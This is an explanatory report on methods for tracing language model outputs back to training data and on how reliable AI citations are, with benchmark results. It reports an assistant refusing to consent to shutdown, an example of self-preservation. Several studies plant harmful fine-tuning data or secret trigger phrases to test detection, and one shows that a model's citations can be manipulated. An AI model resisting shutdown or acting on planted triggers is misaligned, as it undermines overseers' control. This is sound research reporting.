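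Longer lists preserve more information, but the software has to store one for every training example. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that a leading method of this kind spent about 96% of its time loading stored gradients. They stored each compressed gradient as a product of two much smaller pieces, which cut storage by a factor of 2.3 to 20 and let them run the calculation on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million training examples.

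Bayesian influence functions do not use the Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the single set of finished weights with averages over many nearby sets. The method samples these sets by making small random moves around the finished weights that favour low loss. It then measures the covariance between the output and the loss on a training example, which is how the two vary together across the samples.

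The mean of 2, 4 and 9 shows why this works. Suppose the sampled predictions are normally distributed around 5 with a variance of 1/3, as the three losses imply. The covariance between the prediction and the loss on 9 is then the gradient times the variance, −4 × 1/3 = −1.33, which matches the influence function's estimate. In a deep network, the samples also reflect the shape of the loss further from the finished weights, and the method doesn't need an inverse that may not exist. Kreer and colleagues say the method is currently limited to models of about three billion weights and 50 million tokens of data, and that how to choose the sampling settings is still an open problem.

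### Following the training path

All the methods described so far start from the model's final weights. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which uses the training steps that produced those weights. Each time training uses an example, the loss on the output of interest rises or falls a little, and TracIn attributes that change to the example. In practice, TracIn approximates the change as the step size times the similarity between the example's gradient and the output's gradient.

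This can give quite different results from leave-one-out. Suppose a model with one weight starts at 0 and sees two copies of the number 8, with a step size of 0.5. The first copy moves it to 4 and the second to 6. When tested on the number 8, its loss falls from 32 to 8 and then to 2:

| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss when the model saw it | 24 | 6 |
| Rise in loss if it had been missing | 6 | 6 |

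If either copy had been missing, the model would have ended at 4 with a loss of 8. The leave-one-out effects are therefore equal, even though the model learned most from the first copy. TracIn is useful in such cases of preemption because it captures this difference, which leave-one-out effects miss. But it predicts the effect of deletion poorly, since it doesn't account for how the later steps would have changed.

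To save computation, most users run a version that computes gradients only at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that this version gives identical examples identical scores. That makes the scores less dependent on the random order of the training examples, but it also discards the information about which of the identical examples came first.

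A fuller calculation, unrolled differentiation, follows an example's effect through all the later training steps. Each step multiplies an earlier change to the weights by roughly (1 − step size × curvature). With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, only 0.5% of the change remains after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, about 95% remains, so training erases some effects of early data quickly and preserves others. The calculation works even if training hasn't reached the lowest point of the loss, but exact versions need the weights from every step. By 2024, the largest model anyone had run it on had about 300,000 weights.

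In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed for unrolled differentiation with a method called SOURCE. They divide training into a few segments and assume that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each one, which reduces thousands of multiplications to one formula per segment. With the six checkpoints they used, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary influence function with EK-FAC. It predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, particularly for models whose training had stopped early or had several stages.

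For the bank's model, an auditor could treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments. The influence of a leaked hospital file would be its effect on the pretrained weights multiplied by the fraction of that effect that survived fine-tuning. An ordinary influence function cannot separate the stages. But the largest model in the SOURCE tests had 120 million weights, so the method's accuracy on a large commercial model is unknown.

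### MAGIC and exact influence

MAGIC, introduced by Ilyas and Engstrom in 2025, does the unrolled calculation exactly. The software starts from the output and works backwards through every training step. At each step it:

1. restores the weights and the batch of examples as they were at that point;
2. computes how the final output would change if each example in the batch counted for slightly more, and adds the result to that example's running total;
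3. computes how the final output depends on the weights before the step, ready for the step before.

The final totals are the exact influence function of that training run. Saving the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the software saves them at a few steps and recomputes the rest as needed.

Ilyas and Engstrom's fixed-seed tests covered three models:

| Model | Training covered | Outputs studied | Score with 1% deleted |
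|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | All training, on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | Loss on 50 test images | 0.96 |
| GPT-2, a language model with 125 million weights | Fine-tuning on 4,608 passages of Wikipedia text | Loss on 50 passages | Close to 1 |
| Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers | Loss on 32 exam questions | 0.97 |

TRAK and EK-FAC did far worse under the same conditions. Their best score for the image classifier was about 0.25, and neither beat guessing for Gemma-2B. The comparison puts TRAK at a slight disadvantage because it is designed to predict the average of many training runs. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which the score doesn't measure, while the other methods' estimates were of the wrong order of magnitude.

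These are the most accurate predictions of retraining that any influence method has achieved. But both language model tests cover only fine-tuning, so they don't measure the influence of pretraining documents. Accuracy also falls as the share of data deleted grows to 20%, because the method still extends a straight line from the full dataset. For the mean of 2, 4 and 9, it would also estimate that removing 9 changes the mean by −1.33, when the actual change is −2.

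MAGIC also fails when either of two documents would be enough to produce an answer. It gives each document a score near zero, so it wrongly predicts that removing both would change almost nothing. It can still do well on tests that delete random documents, because a random 1% sample will rarely contain every copy of a fact.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes to an example's weight cause small, steady changes in the result. Many standard recipes are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom write that finding a smooth variant can take work. A developer can do this before training, but the requirement is a serious obstacle for an auditor, because retraining with a modified recipe produces a different model from the one that gave the rating. One workaround is to treat the model's weights after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the calculation then leaves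 out any data used before that.

### Spreading the cost over many predictions

MAGIC runs a separate backward pass for each prediction, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on a single processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But their computation hardly increases with more predictions, while MAGIC's increases in proportion, so using MAGIC to study 500 loan ratings would take as much computation as training the model 1,500 to 2,500 times.

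Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by working with weighted sums of predictions. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can produce the influences on any such sum. Suppose two applicants' ratings depend on the same past loans in the same proportions. One backward pass on the sum of the ratings finds this shared pattern, and an additional forward pass through training measures how strongly each rating follows it. With many applicants, the software runs backward passes on several well-chosen weighted sums and approximates each rating's influences as a combination of the resulting patterns.

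Chen and colleagues offer two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE tries to recover the influence scores with the least total error, which favours predictions with large influences. SPELL gives every prediction equal importance and tries to maximise the average linear datamodeling score. For 500 predictions, with 1% of the data deleted, SPELL scored:

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 image classifier | Language model fine-tuned on short stories |
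|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A tenth of the backward passes gives a little over a third of the full score. That beats choosing mixtures at random, which scored 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 passes, but it loses most of MAGIC's accuracy. MAGE recovered the classifier's influence scores with a relative error of only 0.16 from 100 passes, but its datamodeling score was 0.34, below SPELL's 0.45. An auditor with one disputed rating would do better to run one exact pass. Mixtures are better suited to surveying many ratings, where rough scores can help the auditor decide which ones need an exact calculation.

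### What an outside auditor would need

A chat window or an ordinary paid interface isn't enough for any of these methods, because they all need the model's gradients or the loss at altered weights. Beyond that, their requirements differ a good deal:

| Method | Weights | Training data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final weights | Documents under suspicion, and a sample for measuring curvature | The loss function |
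| TRAK | Several models trained on random parts of the data, or checkpoints of one model | All the data in question | Computing power to train the extra models |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | Documents under suspicion | Step sizes |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints (six in the tests) | Documents under suspicion, and samples from each stage | Step sizes, and the number of steps in each stage |
| Bayesian influence functions | Final weights | Documents under suspicion, and data to guide the sampling | Computing power for the sampling |
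| MAGIC, with or without mixtures | Starting weights | Every batch, in the original order | The exact training recipe and seed, and smooth training |

The most accurate method therefore requires the most cooperation. If a bank fine-tuned a purchased model using a smooth training recipe and kept its logs, it could supply everything MAGIC needs for the fine-tuning stage, with the purchased weights as the starting point. Only the supplier could do the same for pretraining. If the bank kept only the final weights, the auditor would have to use EK-FAC or Bayesian influence functions, whose estimates match the results of retraining much less closely.

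A high score from one of the less demanding methods does not prove that the bank trained its model on a file. Grosse and colleagues define influence as the effect of adding a document to the training data, and their formula works whether or not the document was already there. An auditor could compute a score for a hospital file that the bank never had, and the score might well be high if the file resembles data the model did learn from.

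## How well influence estimates work on language models

Researchers have judged influence estimates on language models in two main ways. Some rank the training documents by estimated influence on a given output and read the top ones, which has produced striking results that are hard to verify. Others plant documents in the training data and check whether the methods find them. These tests have produced clearer and more discouraging results, although recent work suggests that part of the problem is fixable.

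### What the rankings seemed to reveal

Grosse and colleagues published the first study of influence estimates on very large language models in 2023. In one example, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it enjoys "living and learning". They ranked pretraining passages by their influence on that reply. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a crew prepares to leave behind Hal, a computer that seems lonely. Another highly ranked passage described a man close to dying of thirst. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages included one about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution and one about a failing coalition government. These passages shared little with the reply except words such as "continue" and "existing".

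This pattern held for other outputs too. In larger models, the influential passages tended to resemble the output in meaning, sometimes across languages, while in smaller models they mostly shared its wording. When a model played a character, the top passages mostly showed or described similar behaviour, which Grosse and colleagues took as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. They also found that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. For example, a passage that names a country and then its capital could influence the answer to "What is the capital of this country?", but one that names the capital first would have almost no influence.

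Grosse and colleagues acknowledged limits to these findings. They computed influence on pretrained models, but the assistant in the shutdown example was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may well have shaped how the assistant talks about itself, and the rankings could not measure that effect. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining text, so they probably missed some more influential passages. The story about Hal is a plausible source for the reply, but they did not test this by retraining the model without it.

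Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same technique to ask whether models retrieve the answers to reasoning questions or work them out. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million pretraining passages. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or linear equations. Each model got only the types of reasoning question it could solve at least 80% of the time. They then ranked all 5 million passages by their influence on each answer, including any working the model wrote out.

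For the smaller model, the top 500 passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found passages containing steps of the solution ranked lower in the sample, so the low figures for reasoning weren't due to a lack of answers in the sample.

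The passages that ranked highly for reasoning questions often demonstrated a method. For slope questions, passages that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap, and control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning didn't show it either.

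If this is right, the bank's loan model might give an applicant a poor rating because of a general rule it learned from thousands of records, each with a small influence. The auditor might then search for one record that links this applicant's medicine to missed payments when no such record exists.

The study's main weakness is that its sample of 5 million passages may have missed rare ones the models relied on. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the top passages were so relevant, but they describe their results as evidence, not proof. They also ignored the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned models wrote the answers. In a smaller retraining experiment, removing the fine-tuning examples with the highest estimated influence reduced a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random. That supports the method for fine-tuning data, but it doesn't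 confirm the pretraining rankings.

### Planted examples

Relevant passages at the top of a ranking are weak evidence that the ranking is right, because a good search engine would also return relevant passages. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set up tests in which they had good reason to know which training examples mattered. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA, which saves computation by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

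In one test, they mixed 20 examples of harmful instructions and answers into a set of 250 fine-tuning examples. Models fine-tuned on harmless examples alone almost never complied with harmful requests, but models fine-tuned on a mixture complied about 90% of the time. The harmful examples, taken together, were therefore responsible. Li and colleagues then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and measured how often each method correctly identified a harmful example as the most influential:

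| Method | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing gradients, with no Hessian | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA, the repeated procedure that Koh and Liang used | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| DataInf, a faster approximation for LoRA | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| RepSim | 97.7% | 96.0% |

Picking examples at random would score 8%, so none of the influence methods beat chance on Llama2-7b. RepSim compares the model's internal activations on a training example with those on a test example, rather than estimating influence. Even RepSim missed most of the group on Mistral-7b, where its top 20 included only 16.1% of the harmful examples.

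Two other tests gave similar results. Influence methods did fairly well at finding training examples that contained a single secret trigger phrase, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three or five different triggers. They also struggled to match a sentence with training examples that expressed the same emotion, though they were nearly perfect at matching arithmetic problems of the same type. These matching tests are less convincing than the test with harmful examples because they assume that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the output, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

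One explanation Li and colleagues offer is that damping, the small number added to the curvature, can overwhelm the Hessian in a large model, so that the formula does little more than compare gradients. This fits their finding that LiSSA performed almost exactly like the method with no Hessian. They also argue that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, which makes the gradients unreliable.

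Their third argument is that changes in weights don't track changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only harmful fine-tuning made the model comply. This argument is weaker, because influence functions measure how a weight change affects the output rather than how large the change is.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared a wider range of methods on practical tasks, and no method came out best on all of them. For one task they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats and asked each method to find them. They then made the task harder by adding safe examples that look similar, such as polite refusals of harmful requests. A score of 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. These are results for a Llama model with about a billion weights:

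| Method | Ordinary chats | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| LESS, a gradient method designed for choosing fine-tuning data | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| RepSim | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| WildGuard, a classifier that detects unsafe text | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods seem to have reacted to the style of the refusals, which mention the same dangerous topics as the unsafe examples. The classifier, which uses only the text, lost almost no accuracy. Attribution may therefore be unnecessary for finding unsafe data, but a classifier can't show whether a particular unsafe document affected a particular output.

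### Keyword search

Keyword search is a simpler alternative to attribution. Its standard form, BM25, scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the document's length. It doesn't use the model, so it returns the same documents whichever model produced the output. Yet it has outperformed influence methods in several tests of fact tracing, the task of finding the training documents that support a fact.

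Jiao and colleagues suspected that those tests were too easy for keyword search because the documents and the questions used the same words. They replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. Keyword search then ranked 24% of the supporting documents in its top 50 for the same Llama model, compared with 49% for EK-FAC and 58% for a method that compares gradients.

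In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) attributed whole sentences written by small models to passages in the training data, testing facts and writing style separately. Their method, DABGO, trains one copy of a model to make the sentence more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks training passages by how much the loss on each passage differs between the copies. To score a ranking, they trained the original model for one step on the top passages and measured how much the sentence's probability changed.

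For a model trained on Wikipedia, the top 20 passages from keyword search moved the probability by 68% and those from DABGO by 77%. With only the top passage, keyword search did better. For a model trained on old books, used to trace an author's style, the top 20 passages from keyword search moved the probability by 104% and those from DABGO by 471%, compared with 43% for random passages. This measure probably favours DABGO, since both rely on small training steps, but DABGO also did better in a test that involved retraining without the top passages for four sentences. Keyword search therefore competes well with DABGO when an output repeats the distinctive words of its source, but not when the connection is stylistic.

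### Invented facts and the CATT benchmark

These benchmarks differ in data, questions and models all at once, so it is hard to tell why a method succeeds on one and fails on another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark called CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark) to vary these properties separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on invented facts, so it could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

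One task uses invented functions that each return the same value for any input. The training documents might explain that f7 returns v7 for every number, where both names are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. These documents include tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The test question, "The output of f7(67) is", uses a phrasing that never appears in them. The other task teaches rules for sorting objects, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue.

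Yu and colleagues taught 50 facts at a time and varied the number of documents per fact. If a fact had 50 documents, they measured what share of them appeared in a method's top 50. For the functions, with results averaged over three training runs, they found:

| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | About 0.9 | Below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Random ranking would score 0.02. The other gradient methods, including TracIn and SOURCE, scored below 0.35. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. RepSim, which did very well in Li and colleagues' tests, was weak throughout. Keyword search did well, largely because each function's unusual name appears both in the question and in every document about that function.

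Yu and colleagues also added distractors, one-line documents that copy the question's format but describe a different function. The distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero, even with one document per fact, and also lowered EK-FAC's score.

Low scores here don't necessarily mean the methods estimated influence badly. Fifty documents that teach the same fact are a case of overdetermination, so accurate estimates of their leave-one-out effects would be close to zero. The distractors may also have affected the answers, because each one ends with the same answer token as its paired function and so teaches the model to produce that token after that phrasing. The number of repetitions also changed with the number of documents. Yu and colleagues kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there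 were 50.

The standard methods could not reliably find the documents a model learned something from, which an auditor needs to do to trace where the model learned it.

### Why the signal disappears, and a partial remedy

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way standard methods average over all the tokens in a document. A training document in the function task has about 250 tokens, but only a few state what the function returns, so the average mostly reflects irrelevant tokens.

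The usual loss makes this worse. That loss, −log p, is known as cross-entropy, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The slopes of the two losses with respect to p are:

- cross-entropy: −1/p
- negative log-odds: −1/[p(1 − p)]

Dividing one by the other gives

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

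The better a model has learned a fact, the less the training tokens that state it contribute to the influence score. Cross-entropy multiplies each token's log-odds gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. If p is 0.99 for the token v7, only 1% of the gradient remains, compared with 70% for a filler word with a probability of 0.3. TRAK's scores include the same factor.

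The remedy has two parts. The first is to compute gradients with the log-odds loss, and the second is to average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Yu and colleagues tested both on the simplest method, which just compares gradients, with 50 documents per function and distractors included. The share of the right documents it found was:

| Tokens used | Cross-entropy | Negative log-odds |
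|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Together, the two changes raised this share by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all versions of the benchmark.

The derivation of the influence function uses the gradient of the training loss, which is cross-entropy. A score based on log-odds may be better at finding the documents that taught the model a fact, but it no longer estimates what would happen if a document had slightly less weight in training. Testing whether it still measures causal effects therefore requires retraining the model.

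Yu and colleagues ran that test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. When they removed the most documents, the log-odds loss increased TRAK's drop from 8% to 40%. Using the log-odds loss and choosing the top tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the simple gradient comparison. Most of the improvement came from the new loss, since choosing the top tokens changed the drops by no more than six points in either direction.

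This test is the best evidence for the remedy because it removes the documents as a group and doesn't depend on anyone's view of which documents should matter. It also suggests that the earlier failures came partly from how researchers computed the scores, and that some scores can improve without a new method.

The benchmark is still far from the bank's situation. Every answer in CATT is a single token, whereas the loan model writes a rating and a sentence or two of reasons. All the facts came from fine-tuning on one task, so the results are only weak evidence about tracing a fact to pretraining. Fine-tuning also damaged the models. The three that Yu and colleagues checked scored 16 to 30 percentage points lower than the original on MMLU-Pro, a general exam. The best number of tokens to average differed between the two tasks, and an auditor would have no answer key for choosing it. None of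 these tests included MAGIC.

### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 7 models and 5 tasks and found that the methods often gave different rankings, which makes the choice of method more important. The methods fall into four groups, according to whether they use gradients, the model's internal states, similarity scores from a separate text-comparison model, or shared words. For each combination of model and task, every method ranked the same 1,000 training documents.

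Rankings from different groups of methods had little in common. The correlation between gradient methods and methods that use a separate text-comparison model was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tried the easier test of using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same group. Across groups, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and the text-comparison models.

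Even methods within the same group could disagree. Full rankings from simple gradient comparisons had almost no correlation with those from an influence function that uses the Hessian, although scores from one method often predicted which of two documents the other would rank higher. This may explain why methods with very different rankings sometimes do equally well on practical tasks, where getting most pairs in the right order can be enough.

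Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could exploit such differences by picking whichever method supports their claim. The bank could run several methods and report the one that ranks the medical records lowest, while an applicant's lawyer could report the one that ranks them highest, and both could describe their calculations accurately. As a precaution, the two sides could agree on a method before anyone sees the results, preferably after testing it on planted records in a similar model.

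That precaution matters because Schoenegger and Roth compared the methods with each other and not with the results of retraining, so their study does not show which method is right. Some disagreement is expected, because similarity in wording is different from influence on the weights. Still, the disagreement means that a statement such as "attribution found no link to the records" is not very informative unless it includes the name of the method and evidence that the method works on that kind of output.

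### Tracing unwanted behaviour and choosing data

Attribution looks more promising when an error in a single score matters less, such as when finding the data behind a general tendency. Developers can check the result by removing that data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that ordinary influence functions are poorly suited to finding such data because they start from one example of the behaviour. The ranking can then favour documents with similar wording over those with a similar meaning.

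Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, for instance by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it. Concept Influence, a method from Kowal and colleagues, estimates how training examples affect the model along that direction. They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, and on real data from the later stages of training. It performed about as well as ordinary influence functions. A simplified version that uses only probes also did about as well and was more than ten times faster.

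Given the results above, matching ordinary influence functions is a modest achievement. The speedup is more useful because it would let developers screen far more data and then confirm the important findings by retraining. An auditor could try something similar by looking for a direction in the loan model that represents illness. That would help show which records taught the model about illness in general, but not whether those records affected one applicant's rating.

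Developers could also use attribution to choose pretraining data. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution is most valuable for explaining why some data helps. A list of influential documents is useful only for the training run that produced it, whereas a general finding, such as that worked examples improve arithmetic, could guide the choice of data for later models. They warn against simply adding more of whatever was influential, because a model may have nothing left to learn from it.

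Their main example is an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. When Coalson and colleagues looked at individual tokens, they found that many high scores came from common words or isolated tokens in harmless text. They then penalised dense clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, about 2% of all tokens, instead of removing documents. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, and the models still wrote fluently. As in CATT, scores for whole documents had hidden a signal that was visible in a few tokens.

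That is a real success, and it was tested by changing the training rather than by a reader's impression of a ranking. It is less clear whether attribution is generally worth the computation for choosing data. Matlin and colleagues say that their position fails if simpler ways of selecting data do just as well for the same total computation. Jiao and colleagues' results are not encouraging. They trained a billion-weight model on data chosen by different methods and averaged its scores on seven tests. At the later of two training stages, random selection scored 49.8, gradient comparison 50.3 and a simple classifier for educational text 50.6. Gradient comparison used about ten times as much computation as the classifier.

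### Long reasoning and reinforcement learning

These experiments leave out much of how the most capable models now reach conclusions. The arithmetic answers that Ruis and colleagues studied contain a few lines of working, but current models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. An influence function estimates how a training document affected the probability of that exact text. A model trained without the document might write different working and still reach the same conclusion, or it might take a different early step and reach another one. The score doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. An auditor could estimate influence on the final rating alone, treating the working as part of the input, but would then miss any document that affected the rating through the working.

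The usual derivation of the influence function assumes that removing one training example leaves the rest of the training data unchanged. Reinforcement learning violates this assumption because the model writes much of its training text during training. A scoring system rewards the model's better answers, and each update makes rewarded answers more likely. If the bank removed one borrower's file from the training tasks, the model would change slightly, write different answers to later tasks and so learn from different text.

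In 2023, Grosse and colleagues named fine-tuning from human preferences as an area for further work, but the tests on planted examples and invented facts have since used fixed collections of text. If the loan model learned the link between pharmacy payments and missed instalments while a scoring system rewarded it for predicting defaults, those tests would give an auditor no reason to trust an influence estimate, whether or not it traced the link to particular borrowers' files.

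## Matching text, citing sources and built-in tracing

Several tools show possible sources of an output without estimating influence. Some search the training data for the same words, some link the output to pages the model read while answering, and others rely on a model whose design makes its predictions easier to trace. These tools are usually much faster than influence estimates, but most don't show whether the output depended on the source.

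### OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace finds parts of a model's output that also appear word for word in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. For a model with 32 billion weights, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, covering every stage of training. It works in five steps:

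1. Find the longest stretches of the output that appear verbatim in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The software multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, which favours long stretches with rare words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
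4. Merge stretches that overlap and snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, the keyword-search formula, using the prompt and the output together as the query.

The first step would be far too slow if the software had to read trillions of tokens each time. Instead, it uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the training data were just "late payments follow late nights", the list would be:

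- follow late nights
- late nights
- late payments follow late nights
- nights
- payments follow late nights

To trace "late payments rise", the software finds where the phrase would fit in this list, just before "nights". The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, and here the entry above shares "late payments". Each step of the search halves the remaining list, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps. The software searches from every position in the output at once. In a test on 98 conversations with outputs averaging 458 tokens, tracing took 4.46 seconds on average.

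In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the user can open a training document with the same words to check the claim. In another, a story in the style of Tolkien contains "I'm going on an adventure", which matches a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. The adventure line is famous from a film of *The Hobbit*, so it probably appears in many other training documents too.

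A match proves that the document was in the training data, because the tool searches nothing else. If the bank's supplier ran such a tool and it returned a page from the hospital database, the auditor would know that the page was in the training data. A search with no matches proves much less, since small changes in wording break up a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. A search could also miss medical records that influenced the loan model's rating, because the rating might not share any words with them.

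### Resemblance, support and dependence

An output can resemble a document, be a claim that the document supports, or depend on the document. Suppose the bank's model, working without a search tool, writes "Seasonal workers miss more payments in winter." Each relation can hold without the others:

- A blog post says "It is a myth that seasonal workers miss more payments in winter." The output resembles the post, but the post contradicts it and appeared after training ended, so it can't have affected the model.
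- A spreadsheet of missed payments by month and occupation shows that the claim is true. It supports the output but looks nothing like it, and it also appeared after training ended.
- The fine-tuning data included thousands of film reviews with confident one-sentence verdicts. Without them, the model would have written that it didn't have enough information. The output depends on the reviews, but they neither resemble it nor support it.

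Research on attribution sometimes measures something other than a training example's influence on the model. Park and colleagues describe fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, but the benchmark they used, FTRACE-TREX, scores methods on whether they find texts that express the fact. A method could therefore score lower for correctly identifying an influential document that doesn't mention the fact.

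*Computational Copyright* (2023) found that perceived similarity can identify the training samples with the most influence on a music generator's output, but misses the broader contribution of the rest of the data. A similarity search is therefore a reasonable way to find records that may have influenced an output, but the records it leaves out may have contributed too.

### Citations of what the model read

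Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they fetch text from the web or a collection of files for the model to use and cite. In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) explain that Anthropic's Claude receives its sources in chunks, each with an ID, and cites the IDs, which the software turns into links. An optional feature copies quotations directly from the source. Pleias-RAG, a family of small open models, writes out the quotations itself, so they may not match the source exactly.

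These systems sometimes cite nothing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no citations in 8.8% of 2,848 answers from four AI search engines. A complete log of the model's inputs is therefore better evidence of what it read than its citations, and would include the applicant's hospital file even if the model never cited it.

A citation also suggests that the passage supports the sentence and that the sentence came from the passage. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested whether cited pages supported the claims in reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. For the 11 commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4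 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Their scoring was strict. It counted uncertain cases as failures, and it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Other measurements are more favourable:

- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes figures from an earlier benchmark of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.
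- *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports a study of Google's AI Overviews in which 11% of claims had insufficient support.

The differences are too large for any single figure to describe AI citations in general, and the companies have since released newer models.

A citation can support a sentence without showing where the sentence came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from what it learned in training and then add a citation that happens to fit. Researchers call this post-rationalisation.

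Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily they could change which passage a model cites. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model five passages and a question. In one example, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in its input.

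This trick moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, compared with 3% on a set using other web pages. Three models trained further to search and answer correctly did no better. A few matching words can therefore determine which passage a model cites, though the original citations may still have been right. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite one that now contains the words.

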